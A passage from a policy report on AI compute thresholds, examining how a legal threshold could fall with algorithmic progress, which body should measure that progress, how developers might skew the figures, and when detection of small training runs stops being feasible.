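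Until then, a law could use performance as a backup to a declining threshold. Developers above the threshold would have duties before training, as they do now. A developer below it would have to notify the regulator if its finished model matched the reference model on a published set of tests. This would catch unusually efficient developers, and the regulator could learn from their reports how far the compute needed to match the reference model had fallen. A developer could still make its model do badly on the tests on purpose, so the regulator would need the power to repeat them.

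## Who should compute the index, and from what data?

Somebody would have to collect such reports, repeat the tests and turn the results into a yearly figure for algorithmic progress. No government agency does this today. The EU's AI Office has the best legal access to the data, because it can require most developers to disclose how much training compute they used. Epoch AI has more experience with the calculation, but it relies on what companies choose to disclose and does paid work for several of them.

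### What the custodian needs

The custodian (the body that computes the index) first needs to know how much compute was used to train recent models. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies with new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. But they are confident that every major developer keeps careful internal accounts of its compute, because compute is so expensive. A custodian with the power to ask for these accounts could therefore get figures that outsiders now have to guess.

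The main weakness of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that its estimate depends on just three families of models, all from Meta, each trained with one recipe at different sizes. More compute totals wouldn't fix this. Companies produce similar data whenever they run small scaling experiments before a large training run. A custodian that collected those results from five or six developers could check whether Llama 3.1 was unusual. That might improve the index more than compute totals for another hundred models would.

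The custodian also needs performance tests that it can repeat under the same conditions. The Rosetta Stone study combined Epoch AI's own test results with results from elsewhere, for which testers had often used different software around the model. The study also notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight in the fit. Somebody could therefore change the index by reorganizing the list of tests. The choice of tests favours particular companies. Some of Anthropic's models did better than the study's equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's showed the reverse. The custodian should fix the tests and their weights before it sees any results.

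Secret test questions make it harder for developers to train for the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a program of this kind in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the program grades models in selected areas on data that only it provides. A custodian would still need each model's training compute to use the results in an index.

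The Rosetta Stone code is public and fitting the equation takes a few seconds, so the custodian would spend most of its time collecting and checking data. Most disputes would probably also be about data, such as whether a model's compute figure is right. Developers could challenge a draft figure before it becomes final, but they would tend to volunteer only evidence that slows the decline. The custodian therefore needs the power to demand the rest of the records. It also needs a deadline after which its own figure stands, or developers could postpone a cut by prolonging a dispute.

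### Publicly funded experiments

Controlled experiments would give the custodian evidence that doesn't depend on which models companies release. Erben and colleagues consider such experiments too expensive at the frontier, but they ask whether enforcement authorities could set aside money for targeted ablation studies. In an ablation study, researchers remove one technique at a time from a training recipe and measure how much worse the model gets.

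The size of the runs determines whether a public body can afford the study. The table scales down Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for the computing in a run of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes eleven runs, one with the full recipe and ten that each leave out one technique.

| Size of each run | One run | Eleven runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $7,000 | $77,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 | $770,000 |
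| 10^24 FLOP | $700,000 | $7.7 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | $77 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | $770 million |

The US government's AI testing center receives $10 million a year, and its British counterpart receives about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A single study at 10^24 FLOP would take nearly all of the American center's budget, and one at 10^25 would take nearly all of the British institute's. Neither budget would come close to covering a study at 10^26. Both could easily afford studies at 10^22 and 10^23, which would still use at least a thousand times as much compute as the runs in Patel and Han's experiments.

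Ablation studies are also an awkward way to measure total progress. If two techniques solve the same problem, removing either one does little harm, so both appear to contribute little. For the index, the custodian would do better to train models with a complete old recipe and a complete new one. Doing this at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would take six runs and cost about $1.6 million. Ablations could then show which techniques produced the gain and whether they help more in larger runs, which would help the custodian decide how far to extrapolate.

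Public experiments can only test methods the experimenters know about. If techniques specific to one developer can change the compute requirement by up to 61x, as the "secret sauce" study estimates, then an experiment with published methods may greatly understate what a leading company can do. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers include material from their own ablation experiments when they notify the Commission of a large run. This would cost the public almost nothing, but only developers near or above the threshold would have to provide the material, and they could leave out the experiments with the largest savings.

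### How developers could influence the figure

A developer planning a run just below the threshold gains from a low estimate of algorithmic progress, because the threshold then falls more slowly. The same developer knows better than anyone how efficient its methods are and has commercial reasons to keep that secret. But a company whose models are already far above the threshold loses little when the threshold falls, and may welcome a fast decline that puts smaller competitors under the same duties. If training above the threshold were banned, every developer that wants to train larger models would gain from a low estimate.

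The simplest way for a developer to lower measured progress is to overstate its compute. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the least compute anyone has used to match a reference model is 2 × 10^25. A year later, a developer matches it with 2 × 10^24. Progress is 10x, and the threshold should fall to 10^25. If the developer reports 4 × 10^24 instead, measured progress is 5x and the threshold falls only to 2 × 10^25. The developer takes on no new duties by overstating, because the model is far below the threshold either way.

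Existing proposals for checking compute figures are mostly designed to catch under-reporting, not over-reporting. Erben and colleagues worry that developers will report too little compute or fail to declare a run, since both help a developer avoid regulation. They propose that each developer calculate its compute in two ways, and that a gap of more than 10x count as evidence of non-compliance. That may be good enough for finding a large undeclared excess, but a 10x error equals a year of algorithmic progress by Ho's best guess.

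The custodian can demand more precision. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the usual shortcut formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Counting rules also have to stay the same from year to year. When a training run mixes number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend calculating compute from the chip's top speed in the smallest format, though they accept that this may overstate the total. Chips often run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switched to this rule could report up to twice as much compute for the same training run.

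Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, because its developer may have underreported it. But such a model could also be the best evidence of real progress. The custodian should therefore audit every model that sets an efficiency record before including it in the index. Few models set records, so this would take few audits. The audits would also protect developers from a threshold that falls too fast because of a competitor's false report or an error like those behind Scher's early figure of 200x.

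Developers can also influence the index without lying. If the custodian closes its list of models at the end of June and the new threshold takes effect in January, a developer could wait until July to release an efficient model, which would then not affect the threshold until eighteen months after its release. Competition would often make waiting expensive. A developer could also keep the model for internal use or make it do slightly worse on the official tests.

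Erben and colleagues see a risk of strategic disclosure in all three updating methods they consider, including the ongoing assessment they favour. Under that method, a company could influence the timing of a change by revealing a capability it never deploys.

The statistical method affects which of these tactics works. An index based on the least compute used at each level of performance doesn't change when a company releases inefficient models, but hiding one very efficient model can lower it a great deal. A regression on all models is less sensitive to any single one, but a company could pull the trend down by releasing several inefficient models. Calculating the index both ways would make either tactic easier to notice.

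### Keeping methods secret

Even an honest custodian could reveal more than developers want. Suppose the published rate jumps from 3x to 10x in a year when only one company released a record-setting model. Competitors would learn that this company had found a large saving and roughly how large it was. Knowing that a saving of that size was possible could help them find it themselves.

The custodian can reduce the problem by asking for less data. To compute the index, it needs the total compute, the date and the test results, but not the training recipe. Erben and colleagues prefer to calculate total compute from the number and type of chips, the training time and the share of the chips' top speed that the developer achieved. These details usually reveal less than the model's design or the amount of training data. Auditors may still need the more sensitive records to check a suspicious figure,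 but they could inspect them on the developer's premises.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would give the technical body's staff supervised access to training code and data, either at the training site or through an approved secure system. It calls for a log of what they look at and protection against copying. They could not take data or storage devices away from the site. These rules are strict because the parties don't trust one another, but a domestic regulator could adopt most of them.

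When one or two companies dominate an industry, government statisticians may withhold a figure or combine it with others so that nobody can work out a single company's results. The index's custodian could similarly publish one rate of progress for all AI developers, rounded to the nearest whole number, and delay the details for a year. But there are so few leading developers that competitors might still guess whose model caused a jump in the rate.

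Secrecy makes the figure harder to check. Anthropic's redactions, for example, meant readers had to take much of METR's report on the company on trust. Readers can accept this in a voluntary report, but a developer who challenges a threshold in court will want to see how the custodian arrived at it.

One solution is to publish an index that uses only public data and check it against a second, confidential estimate. If the two agree within a factor of, say, 1.5, the public figure determines the cut to the threshold, and anyone can reproduce it. If the confidential figure is much higher, the custodian would have to make a larger cut and let a court or a small group of cleared reviewers examine the evidence. Leading companies could still hide some compute savings from the public, but not from the regulator.

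### Who could do it

None of the five obvious candidates has the legal power, the money and the independence to do the whole job alone.

| Candidate | Power to demand data | Resources | Threats to independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Joint Research Centre | Yes, from most developers | Commission staff and outside experts | The AI Office also enforces the threshold | Permanent parts of the Commission |
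| US center at NIST | No, it uses voluntary agreements | $10–15 million a year | Informal reporting to the White House | No permanent director |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, it uses voluntary agreements | About $80 million a year | Part of a government department | Depends on the government of the day |
| Epoch AI | No | $22.7 million grant in October 2026 | One main donor, paid work for developers | Depends on grants |
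| MIRI's technical body | Yes, for runs above 10^22 FLOP | Contributions from the US and China | Either government can veto its decisions | Exists only as a draft |

#### The European Union

The AI Act gives the EU a source of data for the index that expertise cannot replace. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, training time, energy use and design choices, and give the AI Office relevant information on request. These duties also apply below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where most of the models that match earlier ones with less compute would fall.

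However, this duty has a large gap because the Act exempts developers of freely licensed open models unless the model poses systemic risk. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the efficient model in Scher's comparison, is open and took less than a tenth of 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would probably be exempt. Many developers of open models publish enough information to estimate their compute anyway, but the AI Office couldn't count on it. Erben and colleagues add that the Act doesn't make clear whether officials can get data from cloud companies, which would be one of the best ways to check a developer's figures.

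The JRC has given the Commission scientific support on the AI Act since 2020. From September 2024 to June 2025, it worked closely with the AI Office to manage a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues. A yearly index would need a more permanent team. Erben and colleagues make a similar argument for ongoing assessment, because staff who continuously follow the subject build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks.

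The AI Office has a conflict of interest because it enforces the threshold. A higher estimate of progress would support a lower threshold, which would give its staff more models to supervise, and several governments want to raise the threshold. The Joint Research Centre would be a better choice to compute the index, using data that the AI Office collects. Both are part of the Commission, so the Act's scientific panel of independent experts should review the method and publish any objections.

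#### The United States

The Biden administration founded the American candidate as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

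CAISSI has useful access to leading models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release and targeted research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). But the agreements are voluntary, and a company that dislikes the published rate could stop cooperating. In March, NIST (2026) also listed supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy among the center's focus areas. That assignment would make it awkward for the center to publish a figure that brings more American companies under regulation.

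The center's recent history is a bigger problem. The Associated Press reports that the center got a new director in April 2026, lost him within days and lost his replacement a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to that office informally. Some critics fear that the center may change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring it more influence and money.

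Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts it at $15 million and considers even that too little for the center's existing tasks. An index would need additional money. It would also need a legal guarantee of regular publication, because the government may prefer to keep results to itself. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes an executive order that requires several agencies to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of models with developers and researchers. The letter argues for open findings because they help future researchers.

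#### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISSI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading companies' models by agreement. Britain has no compute threshold in law, so the institute doesn't have to supervise the companies whose models would be covered when a threshold falls. This makes it a good candidate to produce a second estimate. But the EU or the United States would be unlikely to let a foreign government's agency determine its legal threshold, and the institute has no power to demand the data it would need.

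#### Epoch AI

Epoch AI already does much of a custodian's work. It maintains the training-compute database that Scher used, runs its own tests and publishes a capabilities index that uses the Rosetta Stone method. Because its data and code are largely public, other groups can check or continue its work.

Epoch AI's independence depends on its funding. Its *Funders* page lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022. About 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. In July it also gave $600,000 for computing, slightly less than one training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost at the prices above. A government that relied on Epoch AI could not be sure that Coefficient Giving would keep funding it.

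Epoch AI also works for the companies it would measure. Its list of clients and collaborators since 2024 includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the EU AI Office and the British government. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone study, and two of its five authors worked there. These ties don't seem to have produced a low figure, since the study's main estimate of 6x a year is twice the older estimate of 3x. But a developer that wanted to challenge an index funded by a competitor would certainly bring them up.

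A developer's money can easily damage trust, as an earlier project shows. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and used it to demonstrate its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on the day of that announcement, and some contributors reportedly hadn't known about it, according to AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency*. OpenAI also commissioned a later, harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 20 of them in a private set, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and looks for full editorial independence when it chooses projects.

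Epoch AI would have to change two further practices to become an official custodian. It invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks, which a custodian shouldn't own. It also makes no policy recommendations, although it might point out, for example, how many developers a threshold would cover. If a law applied its figure automatically, every methodological choice would become a policy decision with large costs for some company. Courts in the United States and the EU also limit how far governments can delegate discretionary powers to private bodies, so an official would have to adopt the figure. Paying Epoch AI for an independent estimate, with a contract that bars it from working for developers on related subjects, would be more practical than making it the sole custodian.

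#### A treaty body

The technical body in MIRI's draft would have better data than any of the others, since it could examine the code and data for every declared run above 10^22 FLOP. Its divisions would include one for technical reviews and one for bringing together information. The United States and China would pay for the body and approve its budget. They could also agree at any time to recall its Director-General, who would otherwise serve a four-year term, renewable once.

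The draft's restrictions would make progress harder to measure. Monitored runs could use only techniques from an approved list, so they wouldn't show how much compute a new technique might save. The technical body can authorize exceptions for activities it considers safe, and could use that power for its own experiments, but either government could veto them. Publishing the results might help someone outside the agreement. The body would therefore have to run a small research program of a kind the treaty otherwise restricts, and keep most of the findings secret.

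### Separating measurement from the decision

A separate body should estimate progress, because an understaffed agency that sets the threshold could otherwise avoid extra work by finding that progress had been slow. If that body published an estimate of 8x progress and the agency cut the threshold by only 4x, the agency would have to defend the difference publicly, for example with evidence that society had adapted to the risk. The two bodies would need a legal agreement to share data, because usually the agency has the power to demand the data that the separate body needs.

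A law could gain further protection by using the median of three estimates, which is hard to manipulate through any one of them. Suppose three groups estimate progress at 7x, 8x and 10x a year. If a developer persuades the first group to report 3x, the geometric mean falls from 8.2x to 6.2x, while the median stays at 8x.

That works only if the groups don't make the same mistakes. At present they often would, because Scher, the Rosetta Stone study and Erben and colleagues all used Epoch AI's data. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, also co-wrote the study for the JRC. Three groups analyzing one database would mostly repeat any error in its compute figures. It would be better to have one estimate from public data, one from confidential reports and one from experiments. In Europe, Epoch AI could provide the first under contract, the JRC could compute the second, and a university group with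 public money for computing could run the third.

Under a treaty, American and Chinese teams could each compute the index from the same inspected records. If their results differed, the agreement could use the higher rate of progress until they resolved the dispute. A government that wanted to slow cuts to the threshold would then have to persuade both teams to accept a lower rate.

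## How far can a threshold fall before it stops working?

Even with an accurate index, a regulator can't lower a compute threshold forever. Each cut brings more models into scope, and eventually the threshold covers training runs so small that nobody can reliably find them. Under a reporting rule, the regulator would probably run short of staff before reaching that point. A ban depends more on detection, because a single hidden run could defeat it.

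### How many models would a falling threshold cover?

The number of models above a threshold grows quickly even if the threshold never moves. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). When they published the forecast in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

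Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power that the world will devote to AI, which they expect to grow by about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of two growth rates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while the growth rate for all AI computing is 3.4x a year in a forecast based on chip supply and data-centre construction. They gave the lower rate three times as much weight. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses.

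They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as the growth rate and the largest model's share of the total. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold, with the 90% interval in brackets.

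| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and their intervals included every actual count. That is a weak test, because they had built the method using data from the same years. They also estimated that 23 AI models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the actual count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

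The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. The database includes only models that are notable for reasons such as high cost, wide use or many citations, so the medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning's upper figure for the end of 2026 is 119 models above 10^25 FLOP, far below Erben and colleagues' upper extreme of 2,007 for dates up to August of that year.

No single law would cover all of these models. The EU wouldn't regulate a model that its developer released only in China, for example, and it is unclear whether the general-purpose rules apply to image and video generators. But the rules may also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast doesn't include.

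All these figures are for fixed thresholds. Suppose a threshold stood at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and fell by 3x a year. By the end of 2027 it would be 1.1 × 10^25 and would cover slightly fewer than 117 models on the median forecast, compared with 47 if it had stayed at 10^26. If it fell by 10x a year, it would reach 10^25 by the end of 2026 and cover 77 models instead of 24. A year later it would be at 10^24, for which Kumar and Manning give no forecast.

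At the end of 2023, the database had 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, so each tenfold cut in the threshold would have multiplied the number of models above it by roughly three to five. The true increase was probably larger, because the database is less complete further below the frontier.

A threshold tied to the largest model would keep the workload much steadier. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one's training compute, with little change from 2025 to 2028. An agency could plan its staffing around that number. But the agency would stop supervising models with any given capability once the largest models used enough additional compute to leave them below the threshold.

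### Old models and small developers

Erben and colleagues would have regulators lower the threshold only as a "last resort", partly because a lower threshold could cover many older models that nobody considers dangerous.

A simple declining threshold can end up covering old models, which don't have the improvements that each cut is meant to offset. Suppose a threshold is set at 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and falls by 3x a year. By 2027 it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, low enough to cover GPT-4, a 2023 model that took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even though GPT-4 was never close to the capability that the legislator had in mind. With the algorithms of 2025, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the original threshold.

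A legislator can avoid this by comparing each model with the threshold for the date it was trained. Under the same formula, the threshold for 2023 would have been 9 × 10^26 FLOP, far above GPT-4's compute. Exempting older models therefore fits the purpose of the rule without exempting any equally capable new model.

Erben and colleagues object that a condition based on development dates would make the rules much more complicated and might still miss frontier capabilities. Developers keep updating their models, so the law would have to specify which date counts. If it is the original training date, a company can add years of improvements to a 2023 model and keep its exemption. Using the date of the latest update could bring a harmless old model into scope after a minor correction. A law could reset the date only after a set amount of further training, but an efficient new method might add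 a great deal of capability with less training than that.

Small developers are harder to exempt, because a small developer's new model may have the capability the rule is meant to cover. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run at the threshold would cost about $290,000 after five years if the threshold were cut to a third each year. If computing per dollar also grew 1.4x each year, the run would cost about $54,000. Many university groups and start-ups could afford that, and for some of them the required safety tests could cost more than the training.

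Kumar and Manning suggest that governments hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. A developer just above the threshold might only have to notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests. The full requirements would apply only if the results were worrying.

This could make a low threshold practical. Suppose a full assessment takes a team of officials a month and a light one takes a day. Assessing 117 models in full would take the team almost ten years. If only 15 of them needed a full assessment, the work would take about 20 months, or less than a year with two teams. The time saved depends on how well the light assessments pick out the dangerous models, even when a developer would rather its model not be flagged.

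Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter post, argues that compute thresholds fail whether governments raise them or leave them alone. If a government keeps raising the threshold, it will regulate only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it leaves the threshold alone, much of the industry will eventually be above it. The post recommends relying on existing law, technical standards and better safety testing, and using compute thresholds at most for reporting.

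A falling threshold would keep those smaller companies in scope, but it would also reach much of the industry sooner. Another problem, raised by Hyperdimensional, is that a threshold gives AI developers one more reason to use less compute. They already want to because compute is expensive, whereas banks generally want to grow even if regulators treat large banks more strictly. Each cut would renew that reason for developers just below the threshold, who might then find savings that make the next cut larger. The effect is probably small, since a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run already has plenty of reason to save compute.

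### The smallest training run that officials could find

Even a well-staffed agency can enforce a threshold only if it can find the people who exceed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would require states to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors monitor. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers and running at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. If the threshold fell below 10^22 FLOP, a violator could exceed it on a permitted, unmonitored cluster in about a week or less.

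If 10^22 FLOP is the floor (F), the number of years until a threshold reaches it is:

n = ln(T0 / F) / ln(g)

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Starting at 10^26 FLOP | Starting at 10^25 FLOP | Starting at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 13.3 years | 10.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 3x | 8.4 years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 5.1 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 10x | 4.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
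| 60x | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

Starting a ban at a low threshold gives it a margin of safety but leaves less room to lower the threshold before it stops working. If the threshold falls by a factor of three each year, it reaches 10^22 FLOP from 10^24 in half the time it would take from 10^26.

These dates are optimistic for a ban, because a determined violator can wait longer than a week. In a year, 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls threefold each year would reach that level in 4.8 years instead of 8.4.

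Officials may also fail to find clusters much larger than 16 chips. MIRI's drafters think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table shows how much training each size of cluster could do in 90 days at the same speed per chip, and when a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to that amount.

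| H100 chips | Compute in 90 days | At 3x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 1,000 | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |

If the threshold fell 3x a year, detection would therefore become uncertain after little more than two years, when 1,000 chips could exceed the threshold in three months. This matters less for a reporting rule, because most companies obey the law if breaking it carries a serious penalty, and a regulator can tolerate a few that don't.

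Cheaper chips also raise the floor, because they let more people own a cluster of a given power. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If the same money buys 1.4x more computing each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls by 3x a year would take about 6.4 years to drop to what a $500,000 cluster can do in a week. MIRI's draft defines the permitted cluster by computing power instead of price, so its limit wouldn't rise as chips improved. But more people could afford a cluster just under the limit, so officials would have more clusters to watch.

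A violator could also combine several permitted clusters. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if working over a network didn't slow them down. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. He warns that lower limits make tracking more intrusive and that a competent violator might disguise the traffic.

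### When compute rules stop being feasible

Barnett argues that if algorithms keep improving, compute-based rules will probably become infeasible eventually. Once an unmonitored cluster is enough to train a dangerous model, lowering the legal threshold makes no difference unless officials also monitor smaller clusters. In his extreme case, someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU.

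When a consumer GPU could train a dangerous model depends on how much compute the model would take today. Suppose it would take 10^26 FLOP, and that the GPU runs at a tenth of the speed of an H100. The GPU could then perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic progress continued at 3x a year, that would be enough to train the model after about nine and a half years, or after about four and a half at 10x a year. Both figures assume that the savings extend to very small training runs. Some methods help only in large runs, so the real date could be much later, or the GPU might never be enough.

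Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a better method. He also thinks nobody can tell in advance when governments will pass the point of no return, since developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. He therefore wants governments to prepare early by recording who owns AI chips, stopping chip-making equipment from spreading to states that might not cooperate, and requiring new chips to report their location securely in order to work.

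One of his proposals would help enforce a low threshold. He suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing from large cloud companies. A cloud company can see that a customer has used 10^22 FLOP, but if the customer owned the chips, no outsider would know. The drawback is that researchers and small companies would depend on a few cloud providers.

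Better monitoring technology could also lower the floor, but it may not arrive in time. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Developers would then need time to replace or modify their existing chips. By then, a threshold that started at 10^26 and fell by 3x a year would already be low enough for a cluster of 100 to 1,000 chips to exceed.

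If a ban comes too late to stop a dangerous model from being trained, lowering the training threshold further doesn't help. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Officials would then have to watch what people do with very small clusters, which a training threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Restricting research so that the threshold can stay where it is

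Governments could instead try to stop algorithms from improving. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training across scattered clusters and on better AI chips. An international office would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research.

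Under the draft, monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before a run began. This would keep new methods out of those runs even if someone published them. A new method in the code would also suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. But the list wouldn't apply to smaller runs, which need no approval.

The restrictions would have to work extremely well, because the drafters think a halt might need to last for decades. Suppose a dangerous model takes just over 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins, and the ban stops working if the compute needed falls to 10^22. For the ban to last 30 years, algorithmic progress would have to stay below about 1.17x a year, compared with the 3x that MIRI cites for recent years. If a dangerous model took ten times as much compute at the start, the limit would rise only to about 1.26x a year.

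MIRI's drafters say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so officials could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They also point to earlier restrictions. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1975, biologists agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with recombined DNA.

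The precedents are weaker than they look. Nobody has settled whether the American rule on nuclear information is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials, so a government can stop someone from building a bomb even if the physics becomes public, whereas a better training algorithm needs only chips that people already own.

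The ban's scope would also be hard to define. The draft permits research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities. But a more efficient way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one. The international office would have to rule on such cases, and cautious researchers might avoid permitted work that seemed too similar to banned work.

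Barnett describes several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government might not let inspectors into its classified programs. Even an honest government then couldn't prove it had no secret research. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would achieve much less. METR's evidence that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic makes this a serious concern.

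The drafters accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. Inspections could also expose sensitive information. The drafters answer the objection that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers by arguing that superintelligence would give far more power to whoever controlled it. That reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that timeline would see decades of surveillance and lost research in exchange for protection from something that might not happen.

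### Would a cap on compute slow algorithmic progress by itself?

If researchers need a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, a ban on large training runs might slow algorithmic progress without any restrictions on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), also by Barnett, examines how much compute past discoveries took. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including ones carried over from the companies' earlier models. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

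Many of the innovations took very little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips from 2016. At the speed that MIRI's drafters assume, 16 H100s could do the same computation in 42 minutes. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation that researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

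Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have made about half of the discoveries under either of two strict caps, a total budget of roughly 10^21 FLOP (the compute used to train GPT-2) or a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's draft is more permissive on both counts. People could own twice as many chips without monitoring, and the limit of 10^22 FLOP applies to each training run, so a researcher could run any number of smaller experiments.

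Losing half the innovations wouldn't necessarily halve progress. If it did, a rate of 3x a year would fall to about 1.7x, and the threshold would take twice as long to reach the floor. But the study doesn't measure how much each innovation improved efficiency, and the transformer, one of the most important, was also among those that took the least compute to discover. A cap that allowed the transformer and blocked a dozen minor improvements would hardly slow progress.

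The estimates could be too low or too high. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and later researchers may have used much more compute to confirm that a method worked in large models, which suggests that the discoveries took more compute than the study counts. But researchers with a strict budget could use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner. The study also excludes post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it covers only part of recent progress.

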